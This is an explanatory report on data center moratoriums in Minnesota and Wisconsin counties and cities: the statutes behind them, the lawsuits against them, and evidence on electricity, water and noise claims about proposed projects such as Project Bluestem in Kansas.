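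Board chair Darek Vetsch told the audience not to confuse the moratorium with a ban. He said state and federal laws would not let the county prohibit data centers, and that if it tried, "we will get litigated and we will lose." He did not name the laws. Monterey Park, California, has adopted a permanent ban, but that does not show that a Minnesota court would uphold one. Given Vetsch's position, residents can expect the study to produce a set of conditions under which a developer can build.

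### Why the moratorium does not cover the Monticello project

Before the hearing, social media posts had spread the idea that the county might delay the Monticello data center. The county issued a correction, which Ingstad Media's *Wright County Officials Offer Clarification on Data Center Moratorium* reproduces. The county still wanted to hear from residents, but the hearing would not affect Monticello's process because cities control their own zoning.

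The correction did not mention that the project site is in an orderly annexation area, where the city and Monticello Township have agreed in advance on how land can become part of the city. In October 2025, the owner of a 3.86-acre parcel connected with the project petitioned the city to annex it. City officials were still working on an annexation agreement with the developer at the end of November 2026. If the city refused to annex the land, the site would stay in the township, where the county's moratorium would probably apply.

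The council postponed its vote on the project's rezoning, conditional use permit and preliminary plat from November 30 to December 17, according to MPR News' *Monticello postpones vote on hyperscale data center* (2026). City staff cited the unfinished annexation agreement and a letter from the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, a nonprofit that is suing over the environmental review. The group argues that the city cannot lawfully approve the project until it revises the review.

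Luke Norquist, a lawyer for the group, said the review did not match the developer's applications. Among other problems, he said, the review underestimated the data center's electricity use, which could exceed that of Minneapolis once the campus is complete. A Wright County judge was due to hear arguments on December 1, but Norquist did not expect an immediate ruling. The lawsuit could therefore still be undecided when the council votes.

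Under the proposed agreements, the developer would pay an estimated $83 million for water and sewer extensions and road improvements, plus any cost overruns. The city expects at least $1.1 million a year in property taxes from the project. Floyd DeBoer, who lives about a mile away, told MPR News that he saw nothing positive in it for the town.

Monica Primeau, who lives across the street from the site, lost to Hilgart by 40 votes in November's mayoral election. She said she did not object to data centers in general but did not want hyperscale ones 300 feet from homes. The April ordinance allows a fully screened data center at that distance.

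### Minnesota's rules for temporary zoning

Minnesota counties and cities adopt moratoriums under separate laws. The table compares the main provisions of the county law (Minnesota Legislature, *Interim Zoning*) and the city law (Minnesota Legislature, *Minnesota Statutes 2023*, 2023).

| | Counties | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for acting | A study is under way or the county intends in good faith to do one within a reasonable time, or the county has held or is holding a hearing on its plan or zoning | A study is under way or authorized, or the city has held or scheduled a hearing on its plan or zoning |
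| Power | To "classify and regulate" uses | To regulate, restrict or prohibit any use |
| First period | Up to one year | Up to one year |
| Extension | Up to one more year | Only on limited grounds, usually for up to 120 days |

Both laws also allow temporary zoning for newly annexed land that has no zoning. The county law does not require the board to make detailed written findings, but the moratorium must protect public health, safety and general welfare.

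The word "emergency" in Wright County's moratorium comes from the county law, which treats all temporary zoning of this kind as an emergency measure. It does not mean the county used a faster procedure or faced an immediate threat. The law lets a county act when it only intends to study an issue, which suggests that it does not have to wait for an application. The county could cite this provision against a developer who argued that there was no emergency because nobody had applied to build in the townships.

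A challenge based on the difference in powers might have more success. The city law expressly lets a city prohibit a use for up to a year, while the county law only mentions classifying and regulating uses. A developer could argue that a complete halt goes further than regulation. But temporary zoning would do little to protect a county's planning if developers could build whatever they wanted in the meantime.

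Counties can extend a moratorium for a second year more easily than cities can. If Wright County is not ready in May 2027, it can renew its moratorium until about May 2028. If a required agency review, or another process required by law or court order, is unfinished 30 days before a city's moratorium ends, the city can extend the moratorium for up to 120 days after that review or process is complete. A city can add up to a year only if it had no comprehensive plan when it adopted the moratorium, according to the Minnesota Legislature.

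To extend a moratorium, a city must also adopt written findings and hold a public hearing 15 to 30 days before the moratorium ends, under the Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota Statutes 2005 Supplement* (2005). A moratorium cannot extend the state deadline for deciding on an application filed before the moratorium took effect, so the city must still act on that application. The city generally has 60 days to decide and can extend the deadline by another 60. If it misses the deadline, the developer gets automatic approval.

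### The lawsuit against Eagan

Eagan, a suburb south of St. Paul, adopted Minnesota's first city moratorium on data centers on February 17, 2026. The council voted unanimously for a one-year pause while the city studied the effects of data centers and cryptocurrency mining. Mayor Mike Maguire wanted to know how a large data center in Minnesota would differ from one in Virginia or Georgia (Colvin, *Eagan places 1-year pause on new data center developments*). He said the size and scope of the new data centers were "giving the Council pause" (City of Eagan, *Eagan establishes data center moratorium*).

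The moratorium covers data centers that are within 500 feet of residential zoning or use more than 20 MW, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's first-ever ban on data center, crypto operations approved*. Colvin's report describes projects that meet both conditions. The moratorium would therefore stop a 5 MW data center next to a neighborhood under FOX 9's version but not under Colvin's. The city's account fits FOX 9's version better because it also gives the 500-foot distance as a restriction on new data centers.

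Eagan Capital, which owns a data center, sued the city of Eagan on June 15. The company is asking for $50,000 and says the city had no authority to adopt the moratorium, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). The $50,000 may be a minimum, because Minnesota's court rules require plaintiffs with larger claims of this kind to ask simply for more than $50,000. The company also argues that only the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission can regulate electricity demand.

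In its answer, the city said staff had found Eagan Capital running temporary cooling units on trailers without the required permits. In May, the council denied an interim use permit because the zoning did not allow the proposed use. The city said it was confident in its position and would vigorously defend the moratorium.

The city law lets a city prohibit any use for up to a year while it carries out a study, so Eagan has a strong answer to the broad claim that it lacked authority. The electricity argument is harder to judge. Eagan did not set rates or tell a utility whom to serve, but it used a project's electricity demand to decide whether the moratorium applied. The city could reply that megawatts are just a convenient measure of a data center's size.

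No ruling had been reported by early December. The moratorium is due to end on February 17, 2027, possibly before the court decides whether it was valid. A claim for damages could continue after that date.

A trial court's decision would not bind other Minnesota courts, although lawyers for developers and local governments would cite it. A precedential decision on appeal would carry more weight, but if it addressed only the city law, it would not settle what counties can do under the county law. A ruling that local governments cannot regulate electricity demand would probably limit counties too.

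Even then, Wright County's moratorium would be less exposed than Eagan's because it apparently has no megawatt threshold. The county would need to be more careful with its permanent rules. If it wanted stricter standards for large data centers, it could define "large" by floor area or acreage instead of electricity use.

### Moratoriums in other Minnesota cities and counties

Inver Grove Heights, another suburb south of St. Paul, voted 3–2 on June 26 to adopt a one-year moratorium. QLevr, a Florida developer, had threatened to sue if the city put its planned 54,000-square-foot data center on hold. Residents offered to support the city, and many were willing to let it spend taxpayer money on legal fees, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers*. The council also postponed its review of QLevr's site plan after residents submitted a petition with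 more than 700 signatures asking the state's Environmental Quality Board for an environmental review.

The Inver Grove Heights council exempted the project that had brought residents to the meetings in September. The project was already in the works when the moratorium passed, according to *Inver Grove Heights exempts data center project from city moratorium* (MPR News, 2026). When the council voted for the exemption, the city faced a lawsuit and possible damages in the tens of millions of dollars, according to *Inver Grove Heights City Council approves moratorium carve-out for proposed data center* (Coen, 2026). The moratorium remained in place for other developers.

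Brown County, in southern Minnesota, avoided that problem by acting before any company approached it. Its November moratorium gives staff a year to write standards. Commissioner Anton Berg told residents that counties had been strongly advised at data center workshops not to sign nondisclosure agreements with developers, The Journal reported.

In St. Cloud, northwest of Wright County, the city council rejected new data center rules in November. It then voted 4–3 to consider a one-year moratorium after hearing from the public in December (Marohn, 2026, *St. Cloud rejects new rules for data centers, moves closer to moratorium*).

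### Wright County's workgroup

On June 16, four weeks after adopting the moratorium, the Wright County board approved a workgroup to recommend data center rules. Its members include Vetsch, Moynagh, and planning commission members Charlie Borrell and Randy Wilson. The county could appoint up to ten more people, and the seats it advertised included two for township supervisors and one for a local utility, according to KRWC's *Residents Sought to Serve on Wright County Data Center Moratorium Workgroup*.

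The workgroup was to meet monthly and help write an ordinance for the board's approval, according to Ingstad Media's *Wright County Recruiting Residents for Data Center Workgroup*. Among other things, it was to weigh economic development against long-term effects on the environment, infrastructure and communities.

No draft ordinance had become public by early December. Monticello needed at least nine months to write its rules, and a county process that began in mid-June would reach nine months in mid-March 2027. That would leave about two months for hearings and a vote before the moratorium's first year ends, though the board could renew it.

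## Dane County, Wisconsin: an 18-month moratorium on hyperscale data centers

In late January 2026, DeForest, a village of 12,000 people north of Madison in Dane County, gave up on a $12 billion data center that the Virginia company QTS wanted to build next to it. The proposal had already led the chair of the county board to create an advisory committee on data centers. On June 4 the board adopted an 18-month moratorium on hyperscale data centers to give the committee time to finish its work. Wisconsin law forbids counties from adopting a "development moratorium," and the board acted only after the county's lawyers concluded that a pause on zoning permits didn't count as one. The moratorium covers 26 of the county's towns and would probably not have stopped the QTS project.

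### The project DeForest turned down

DeForest would have had to annex the 1,600 acres that QTS chose in the neighboring town of Vienna. Village staff were meeting with QTS and the utility Alliant Energy by March 2025, seven months before the public heard of the proposal, according to *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project* (Kertscher, 2026). In January 2026, the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch reported that DeForest and other communities had worked on data center proposals in secret for months. The next day, village officials declared the project "no longer viable."

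Three weeks earlier, the village had announced a draft agreement with more than a dozen requirements for QTS. The company would have guaranteed $1.2 billion in taxable property, worth about $12 million a year to the village, the schools and other local bodies. The $1.2 billion was only a tenth of the project's announced cost, probably because much of the money would have gone into servers and other equipment that Wisconsin does not tax as property. QTS would also have paid tens of millions of dollars toward the Yahara River, affordable housing and other needs, and the agreement included protections for neighbors and electricity customers. Tyler Byrnes, a researcher at the nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum, told Kertscher that other development agreements did not have such terms.

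Few people paid attention to them. Kertscher attributes the village's retreat to outright objections to data centers, misinformation about their effects and anger over the secrecy. Better terms could not have satisfied people who opposed data centers outright, but the others might have listened if the village had negotiated in public.

### The advisory committee

County board chair Patrick Miles proposed the committee in the fall of 2025, soon after the QTS plan became public. According to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*, he said that residents near other Wisconsin projects felt nobody was listening to their concerns, and that the industry seemed reluctant to be open about the facts. The committee includes municipal representatives and experts on energy and the environment. In Business Madison puts its membership at 11, but the law firm Boardman Clark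 puts it at 13 in *Wisconsin's Local Government Response to Hyper Scale Data Centers*.

The committee was to report within a year, according to Dane County's *County Board Chair Proposes Creation of an Advisory Committee on Data Centers*. It first met in February 2026. By mid-May it had heard presentations on the basics of data centers, land use and farmland preservation but was still scheduling sessions on economics, water and energy, Isthmus reported. By then, Miles expected the work to end in May 2027.

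### What state law forbids

Miles had also wanted a countywide moratorium in the fall. He dropped the idea when county lawyers told him that state law "explicitly" prohibited it, according to Isthmus.

Wisconsin's county zoning statute provides that a county board "may not enact a development moratorium" under its zoning power or any other law. But a separate statute defines that term narrowly, as "a moratorium on rezoning or approving any subdivision or other division of land" by the maps that state law requires. A land division splits a parcel into lots. The definition does not mention zoning permits, which allow a specific building or use on a piece of land.

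Cities, villages and towns may adopt development moratoriums, under conditions that the Wisconsin Legislature sets out in the same statute:

- A registered engineer must state in writing that the moratorium is justified by a likely shortage or overburdening of public facilities. If the reason is a threat to health or safety, a public health professional can write the report instead.
- The local government must hold a public hearing, with notice at least 30 days ahead.
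- The moratorium can last no more than 12 months, with one extension of up to six.

DeForest could therefore have frozen rezonings for data centers if an engineer had supported it. Dane County could not do so under any conditions.

The definition's focus on dividing land goes back to a dispute in the town of West Point. In 2005 the town stopped accepting applications to divide land while it wrote a comprehensive plan. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld the halt in *Wisconsin Realtors Ass'n v. Town of West Point*. The Realtors then persuaded the legislature to pass the 2011 act that created the current rules, according to the Wisconsin Towns Association's *Exploring Local Moratoria in Wisconsin* (2020).

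### The way around it

Manitowoc County, on Lake Michigan, adopted a data center moratorium on April 28, 2026. Before the vote, WTAQ, a Green Bay radio station, described the measure as a halt on accepting applications and granting permits or approvals for data centers. The final text states that the measure is not a development moratorium.

Dane County's advisory committee discussed this at its May 12 meeting. Miles then asked the county's lawyers to reread the statutes with Manitowoc's wording in mind, and this time they found that a moratorium of this kind avoided the prohibition.

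On the wording alone, Dane County has the stronger argument. The definition of a development moratorium covers rezoning and land division, and a zoning permit is neither. The prohibition also leaves in place whatever authority counties have to adopt other moratoriums. Richard Loeza, an analyst at the state's Legislative Reference Bureau, said counties could adopt any kind except a development moratorium, according to WTAQ's *Why Wisconsin state law can complicate data center moratoriums for county governments* (2026). The history of the 2011 act also supports the county, because the legislature was responding to a town that had stopped all land divisions, not to a pause on one type of building.

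A developer could still argue that the moratorium suspends rezonings for data centers in practice. A company that wanted to build on farmland in one of the 26 towns would probably need a rezoning first, since the county found in its own resolution that data centers are inconsistent with its zoning ordinance. The county cannot suspend that rezoning request, but the company would have little reason to pursue it if it could not apply for a permit afterward. The board can still reject a rezoning on its merits. If it rejected every one simply because the moratorium was in force, the developer's argument would become much stronger.

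Dane County's measure may also be weak because it is a resolution, while the zoning statute lets a county board adopt zoning regulations "by ordinance." A developer could claim that a resolution cannot suspend permits that an ordinance makes available. Manitowoc County passed an ordinance, and neighboring Sauk County drafted its own 18-month moratorium as an amendment to its zoning code.

The county zoning statute requires courts to interpret a county's powers liberally, in the county's favor. But in *Cohen v. Dane County Board of Adjustment*, a 1976 case that the Wisconsin Legislature cites in its notes to the statute, the state supreme court held that zoning ordinances should be read in favor of the free use of private property.

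Manitowoc County's statement that its measure is not a development moratorium does not prevent a court from deciding that it is one. State Representative Shae Sortwell, who also sits on the Manitowoc County board, told WTAQ that the county's lawyer expected the moratorium to survive because it was temporary, but the legislature forbids counties to adopt development moratoriums, which are also temporary. Sortwell also doubted that anyone would sue, and the absence of a lawsuit may protect the moratorium more than either argument. No lawsuit over Dane County's moratorium had come to light by early December.

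The pause stops Dane County from accepting applications as well as approving them because, under state statute, Wisconsin generally judges a zoning application by the rules in force when the developer submits it. If the county accepted applications during the pause, it could end up in the same position as Leavenworth County with Project Bluestem.

### From all data centers to hyperscale ones

As introduced on May 15, Resolution 2026 RES-039 would have stopped zoning permits for data centers of any size in the towns under county zoning, according to Dane County (2026). The board's Zoning and Land Regulation Committee narrowed it to hyperscale data centers on May 26 and passed it unanimously. (Isthmus dates that meeting to May 25, which was Memorial Day.) The full board approved it unanimously on June 4.

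County Executive Melissa Agard signed the resolution within days. But she said the county had to be careful not to create unnecessary barriers to innovation and economic growth, WisPolitics reported.

The moratorium defines a hyperscale data center as one that has both at least 5,000 servers and at least 10,000 square feet of floor space. Miles told In Business Madison that this exempts companies that need a much smaller data center for their own operations, and gave the example of Epic, the large medical-records company based in the county. Without the change, a town business that wanted a small server building would have had to wait 18 months because of a dispute over projects hundreds of times larger.

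Ten thousand square feet is small for a building with 5,000 servers, so the server count will usually decide whether the moratorium applies. That count is an imprecise measure of a data center's effects. Five thousand ordinary servers might need 2 or 3 MW. A server built for AI, with eight specialized processors, can draw about 10 kW, so 4,999 of them would need about 50 MW before cooling. Dane County's moratorium would not cover that data center, although New York's 50 MW freeze probably would. This gap in coverage is unlikely to matter for a campus as large as the QTS proposal, which would have far more than 5,000 servers of any type.

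### Where the moratorium does not apply

The moratorium covers 26 of the county's 60 local governments. The rest are eight cities, 20 villages and six towns with their own zoning, according to WisPolitics.

The six towns are Berry, Blue Mounds, Bristol, Springfield, Sun Prairie and Westport. They left county zoning under a 2016 state law that Isthmus describes as written just for Dane County. Westport has since adopted its own moratorium.

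Vienna is not among the six, so the land QTS wanted is under county zoning and the moratorium now covers it. But QTS planned to build only after DeForest had annexed the land, which would have put it under village zoning. A developer could try the same thing today, and the moratorium adds a reason to do so, because a village without a moratorium can consider a project that the county will not.

When a city annexes town land for a data center, the town permanently loses the land as well as its say over the project. The city of Beaver Dam, northeast of Madison, annexed town land for a data center that Meta proposed. The Dane County Towns Association supported the county's moratorium in May, according to Isthmus.

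According to Dane County's announcement of the vote, Miles asked cities, villages and the six towns to adopt similar pauses so that no community would be "left without the benefit of this research." Until they do, the main check on annexation is that the village or city must agree to take the land. Public pressure can be enough to prevent an annexation, as residents showed in DeForest.

### Due diligence or red tape

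Miles called the moratorium prudent and said the committee was trying to be "as agnostic as possible" about whether data centers were worth having. He told WisPolitics that 18 months was a reasonable time to understand the advantages and disadvantages, and that people lose trust when somebody pushes them to decide quickly.

Wade Goodsell of Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposes any effort to slow development. He said communities had to choose whether to show businesses "red tape or red carpet," and that a moratorium signaled red tape "loud and clear." Jim Nemec raised the same worry in Otoe County, Nebraska.

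Madison offers a little evidence of how developers respond to a moratorium. In March, about two months into the city's pause, its planning director confirmed that Cloverleaf Infrastructure, the developer of Project Bluestem, had approached the city about a site on the far east side. But Cloverleaf may have made contact before the pause began, and the city had no active data center proposals by late November. Goodsell's argument is also weaker against the final resolution than against the original, because the final version no longer covers ordinary businesses that need servers.

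Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, took a milder view than Goodsell. She does not favor moratoriums but told WisPolitics that it was "not a terrible thing" for communities to take time to decide what type and size of data center they wanted. She also agreed with Miles that developers had to be transparent about their goals.

The moratorium does little to improve transparency. People in DeForest were angry that officials had negotiated for months without telling them, and the county's pause on applications does not prevent such private talks. State lawmakers introduced bills in their last session to limit what developers and local officials could keep secret, but passed none of them.

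### The Madison and Manitowoc County moratoriums

Madison and Manitowoc County both acted before Dane County, and each drew the line between large and small data centers in a different way.

| | Madison | Manitowoc County | Dane County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | January 2026 | April 28, 2026 | June 4, 2026 |
| Length | Up to one year | 18 months | 18 months |
| Data centers covered | More than 10,000 square feet | More than one petabyte of data | At least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet |
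| Where it applies | The city | Land under county zoning, mainly in three towns | 26 towns under county zoning |

Madison's pause covers only data centers that are the principal use of a property, according to Moratorium Nation's *Wisconsin Moratoria* (2026), so a server room inside an office building or hospital is exempt. The city acted because its zoning code neither defined data centers nor set standards for them. Planners had classified existing data centers under various other uses, which made it hard even to count them.

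The towns of Mishicot, Two Creeks and Two Rivers requested the moratorium in Manitowoc County. Cloverleaf and NSI Land Services had offered to buy land from several Mishicot farms. The county board voted unanimously for the moratorium after lengthening it from 12 months to 18, WHBL reported.

NBC 26 reported the moratorium's threshold as one petabyte of storage, or a million gigabytes. Fifty 20-terabyte hard drives hold that much and would fit in a single rack, so the moratorium could cover quite small facilities. Storage is also a poor guide to a data center's demand for power and cooling, which depends much more on how much computing it does.

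Neither county's method works everywhere in Wisconsin. In Brown County, which includes Green Bay, every city, village and town has its own zoning. A county moratorium would therefore have applied to no land, and the county board declined to consider one (The Daily Reporter, 2026; WisPolitics).

Alderman Alanza Grawien said Dane County's moratorium inspired the one she sponsored in Sheboygan, where no data center company had approached the city, according to The Business News' *Sheboygan Common Council unanimously passes 12-month data center moratorium* (2026). Sheboygan's council passed its moratorium in August.

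### Draft rules since June

Dane County had published no draft data center rules by early December 2026. If the advisory committee finishes in May 2027, as Miles expected, the county will have about seven months to turn the committee's findings into zoning regulations before the moratorium ends in early December 2027. Monticello, Minnesota, spent longer than that on its ordinance.

Manitowoc County is further along. County Executive Tyler Martell said the plan commission and the county's lawyers had nearly finished a draft ordinance, Seehafer News reported.

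Madison has gone furthest. In November, Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway and Alder Derek Field proposed permanent rules to replace the city's moratorium, which expires in January 2027. The rules would cap data centers at 75,000 square feet per zoning lot, with no exceptions, according to Focal News' *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026). An earlier draft set the cap at 100,000. The rules would also bar data centers from residential districts and allow those above 50,000 square feet only in certain industrial and airport zones, at least 500 feet from land zoned for housing. Any data center of 10,000 square feet or more would need a plan to limit noise and would have to be at least 1,000 feet from other large ones.

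The separation rule prevents developers from getting around the cap by placing several 75,000-square-foot buildings side by side. Together, the two rules would keep hyperscale campuses out of Madison but allow all of the city's existing data centers. Planners had expected the council's final vote in December, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*.

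Dane County could copy much of this for its 26 towns, but a strict county ordinance wouldn't limit the villages' power to annex land. A state law could set the same minimum rules for towns and villages. Dianne Hesselbein and Greta Neubauer, whose Democratic caucuses take control of the legislature in January, plan new restrictions on data centers, but neither favors a statewide moratorium, according to WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026). State Senator Jamie Wall also wants lawmakers to reconsider Wisconsin's sales tax exemption for data centers.

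## Power, water, noise and taxes: how far the claims on each side hold

Residents in all four states raised much the same objections to data centers: higher electric bills, drained wells, constant noise, diesel fumes, and tax breaks that bring few permanent jobs. Developers replied that large customers cover the cost of serving them, that new cooling systems use hardly any water, and that local budgets benefit overall. The residents have the better evidence on sales tax and permanent jobs. The developers are mostly right about water, provided they commit to cooling systems that do not evaporate it. Kansas makes large electricity customers pay most, but not all, of the cost of serving them.

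Many of the available figures come from organizations with a stake in the outcome. The Kansas Department of Commerce recruits data centers, and its slide presentation *Data Centers in Kansas* (Hughes) reports 20 open projects worth $25.4 billion. The utility Evergy will sell more power if those projects go ahead.

### How much electricity 600 MW is

If Project Bluestem ran at full power all year, it would use about as much electricity as 498,000 average Kansas households, a number equal to 38% of the state's residential customers. This assumes a size of 600 MW, the lower of the two reported, which comes to 5,256,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 8,760 hours. The average Kansas household used 880 kilowatt-hours a month in 2025, or 10.56 MWh over the year, according to *Electricity Affordability in a Time of System Investment* (Grady, 2026), a presentation by an official at the state's utility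 regulator. Kansas had 1,317,095 residential electricity customers in 2024, according to the EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a federal table.

Data centers do not run at full power all year. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *Data Center Myth-Busting Reference Guide* (2026) cites a load factor of 82% for large data centers in Virginia, meaning their average power use was 82% of their peak. The table applies that figure to both of Bluestem's reported sizes.

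| Peak demand | Kansas households, at full power all year | Kansas households, at an 82% load factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| 600 MW | 498,000 | 408,000 |
| 1,200 MW | 995,000 | 816,000 |

The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites an estimate that all the data centers in Kansas now use 0.4 million MWh a year. Even at 82%, the 600 MW version would use more than ten times that amount.

News reports have often understated these loads. Ledonne equated 75 MW with 25,000 homes, and Axios' *Kansas passes new energy rules for data centers, other big consumers* (2025) put it at about 1,500 times a typical household's use. At the average Kansas household's use, 75 MW running all year would supply about 62,000 homes. The 25,000 figure may be based on homes' peak demand, but the Axios figure is too low by a factor of about 40.

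Residents also fear blackouts. Evergy may not begin serving a very large customer until it has enough capacity, and it must keep a reserve of 15% to 38% above its highest load, depending on the season. A sudden drop in demand can also destabilize the grid. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in Northern Virginia made 60 data centers disconnect at once, leaving the grid with 1,500 MW more power than it needed, and operators had to step in to prevent a cascading outage. The Commerce Department's guide includes this incident, although it weakens the department's case. Grid operators now require large data centers to stay connected through short disturbances.

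### Who pays for new plants and lines

On November 6, 2025, Kansas regulators approved a separate set of rates and contract terms, called a large-load tariff, for new Evergy customers that expect to need 75 MW or more. The Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves large load rate plan with consumer protections* (2025) lists the parties to the settlement behind the tariff, including Evergy, Google, a data center trade group, the Sierra Club and the Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board, a state agency that represents households and small businesses.

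Under Evergy's *Large Load Power Service* (2025), a customer signs up for at least 12 years, plus up to five more while it builds up to full power. Each month it pays for at least 80% of the demand it contracted for, whether it uses the power or not. For a 600 MW contract, that is 480 MW. At the tariff's rates, the demand charge alone would be about $11 million a month in summer and $10 million a month in the other eight months, or about $124 million a year. Transmission charges and other fees would add to that.

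The customer also posts collateral equal to two years of minimum bills, about $248 million in this example. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum bill for every month left in the contract, and more if it gives less than three years' notice.

Evergy says these customers pay up to 20% more than existing large customers for demand, the part of the bill based on peak use. The Commerce Department's guide gives a premium of 7% to 10%, apparently for the whole bill. Both figures can be right because energy rates under the tariff are lower. Senate Bill (SB) 98, the state's sales tax exemption law, also bars data centers from a discounted electric rate available to other large industrial customers.

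These terms address the simplest version of the residents' claim, that households would pay for a data center's own substation or for power it ordered but never used. But other customers still face some risk.

Shared transmission lines are the clearest example, because ordinary customers can end up paying part of the bill for a line that a data center made necessary. The commission assigns a data center the cost of upgrades needed "solely" to serve it. The regional grid operator, the Southwest Power Pool, directs wider network upgrades, and federal regulators oversee how it divides the cost among those who benefit. The Commerce Department's guide therefore overstates what the industry must pay when it says that large users must pay for any transmission upgrades their facilities require. Evergy's *Data Center Facts and FAQs* (2025) is more careful, saying that data centers pay all "direct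 costs."

Power plants also outlast data center contracts. The Kansas Corporation Commission put the cost of Evergy Kansas Central's half share of two new gas plants at about $1.6 billion. Gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. If a data center leaves after 17 years, Evergy will have to find another buyer for the capacity or seek the remaining cost from its other customers.

If the 600 MW data center's owner went bankrupt and the site shut down with five years left on its contract, it would owe about $620 million in minimum bills, and the full collateral would cover only 40% of that. A company with a strong credit rating and enough cash can have 60% of its collateral waived, which would leave about $99 million in collateral. The waiver makes sense for a company the size of Microsoft, as long as that company itself guarantees the contract. Residents near Tonganoxie cannot yet judge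 whether Bluestem would have such a guarantee, because Cloverleaf has not named the company that would run it.

The Citizens' Utility Ratepayer Board supported the settlement but warned in *KCC Approves Large Load Rate Plan for Evergy* (2025) of "stranded or under-utilized" plants if the expected demand never arrived. Missouri regulators, who were considering similar terms, wrote in a brief that the agreement would "subsidize" big users and that its supporters had "grossly overstated" the protection for existing customers, Axios reported. Google, which stood to become one of those big users, called this "alarmist." That fall, Missouri's commission also approved a special rate for large users.

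An Evergy spokeswoman said in The Lawrence Times' *New Kansas rules set guidelines for data centers, big power users* that certain state incentives could lead to a special contract instead of the tariff. Under the tariff's terms, companies in listed industries such as manufacturing and logistics can choose such a contract. The list does not include data centers by name, so the exception probably does not apply to them.

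Evergy says that existing customers are protected and that data centers will also reduce future rate increases by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. *Winning the AI Race* (Guo and Seshadri, 2026) cites research by Watten, Bistline and Blanford, who estimated that data centers slightly lowered average US electric rates from 2015 through 2024 but warned that the effect could reverse if demand grows faster than supply. Even if a tariff assigns the cost of a new plant to data centers, a power shortage can still raise the market price for everyone. Evergy's chief executive said in November 2025 that possible new customers represented another 2,000 to 3,000 MW of peak demand beyond the company's forecast, so the 2015–2024 estimate is a weak guide to future rates.

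Data centers also did not cause every rate increase people have already seen. In September 2025, Kansas regulators let Evergy raise its rates by $128 million to recover the cost of replacing aging equipment and making the grid more reliable, according to the Kansas Corporation Commission's *KCC approves unanimous settlement agreement in Evergy rate case* (2025).

Wisconsin's protection is less consistent. In April 2026, its regulators ordered We Energies customers that need 100 MW or more to pay the full cost of plants built for them and to commit for 15 years. Two weeks later, they approved a 10-year commitment for Meta's data center in Beaver Dam, which is served by Alliant, the utility that was also working with QTS near DeForest. Guo and Seshadri, economists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, want the state to build data centers without subsidizing them. They calculate that a typical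 household would pay $8 to $10 more a month if weaker rules let We Energies' parent company shift a quarter of its data center costs to other customers. That assumes 40% of the company's planned spending serves data centers. If 25% does, the increase would be $5 to $6.

### Cooling and water

Almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the way the building gets rid of that heat determines how much water it needs. An evaporative system cools by evaporating water and has to replace it constantly. An air-cooled system uses fans and chillers. A closed-loop system, which both Cloverleaf and DAMAC propose, recirculates its liquid. Hughes gives daily figures for a 100 MW data center, and the last column scales them to 600 MW.

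| Cooling method | Gallons a day, 100 MW | Gallons a day, 600 MW |
|---|---:|---:|
| Evaporative | 1–3 million | 6–18 million |
| Air | 12,000 | 72,000 |
| Liquid piped directly to the chips | Nearly zero | Nearly zero |

DAMAC estimated that its Edgerton warehouse would use about 30 million gallons of water a month with evaporative cooling. That matches the low end of the first row for a load of roughly 100 MW.

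The Commerce Department's guide gives a much lower figure for evaporative cooling, 530,000 gallons a day for 100 MW, citing the International Energy Agency. The Kansas Legislative Research Department, which works for lawmakers and does not recruit companies, describes the same number as an average across all cooling methods, with only about 190,000 gallons used on site. If that is right, the guide's figure is an average rather than the worst case, and it understates how much water evaporative cooling uses.

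Closed-loop cooling does not guarantee low water use, because the heat that the liquid carries away from the servers still has to leave the building. A system that removes this heat with fans uses almost no water after the first fill, but one that passes it to an evaporative cooling tower uses water every day. This may be why the Commerce Department's guide says closed-loop cooling can cut freshwater use by "up to 70%" and not to zero. Microsoft's newer designs avoid evaporation, which the company says saves more than 125 million liters (33 million gallons) a year at each data center. A rule that requires only a "closed loop" would still allow a cooling tower, so a county that wants the savings would need to limit daily water use or ban evaporative cooling.

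Saving water has a price. Air cooling takes more electricity, and many power plants use water themselves.

In Kansas, the usual comparison for a data center's water use is farming. The state's chief water engineer said that a million gallons a day for a year would irrigate about six circles of corn, the round fields watered by a rotating sprinkler. At that rate, a 600 MW data center with evaporative cooling would use the same amount of water as 36 to 108 circles. In southwest Kansas, a developer called Triple Oak Power bought more than 6,000 acres that now use 3.2 billion gallons a year, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Western Kansas data center project might use less water than farming*. The company expects to cool with air about 90% of the year and by evaporating water in the hottest months. A data center there could well use less water than the crops it replaced. On unirrigated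 pasture, however, any cooling water would be new demand.

According to the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Data Center FAQ* (2026), cooling is an industrial use of water, and the state reviews that demand through a permit if the data center pumps its own water, but not if it buys from a city or a rural water district.

A data center that wants its own wells can apply for a new water right in areas where the state still grants them, but the wells must stay within the safe yield and far enough from existing ones. Elsewhere, the developer has to buy an existing right. If it buys irrigated land, it can convert only the water that the crops historically consumed. For example, if a farmer pumped 100 million gallons a year and 20 million soaked back into the ground, the data center could use 80 million. The state cannot approve a new right or a change that would impair an existing right. It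 notifies nearby landowners by mail, and the owner of the right must meter the water and report its use each year.

If a project like Bluestem needs only as much water as an office building, it will probably buy from a public supplier and never need the permit. The supplier would then have to use its contract to enforce any promise about water.

Residents have also worried about polluted water. The Commerce Department's guide finds no evidence for claims that data centers release "black sludge." Evaporative cooling systems do discharge some water, which is warmer than when it came in and contains concentrated minerals and small amounts of treatment chemicals. Releasing this water into a stream requires a permit, and a city can require treatment before the water enters the sewer.

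### Decibels at the property line

The Commerce Department's guide lists outdoor cooling equipment at 55 to 75 decibels and backup generators at 85 to 100, measured at the source. Neighbors need to know the total noise level at their own property line, which these figures don't measure.

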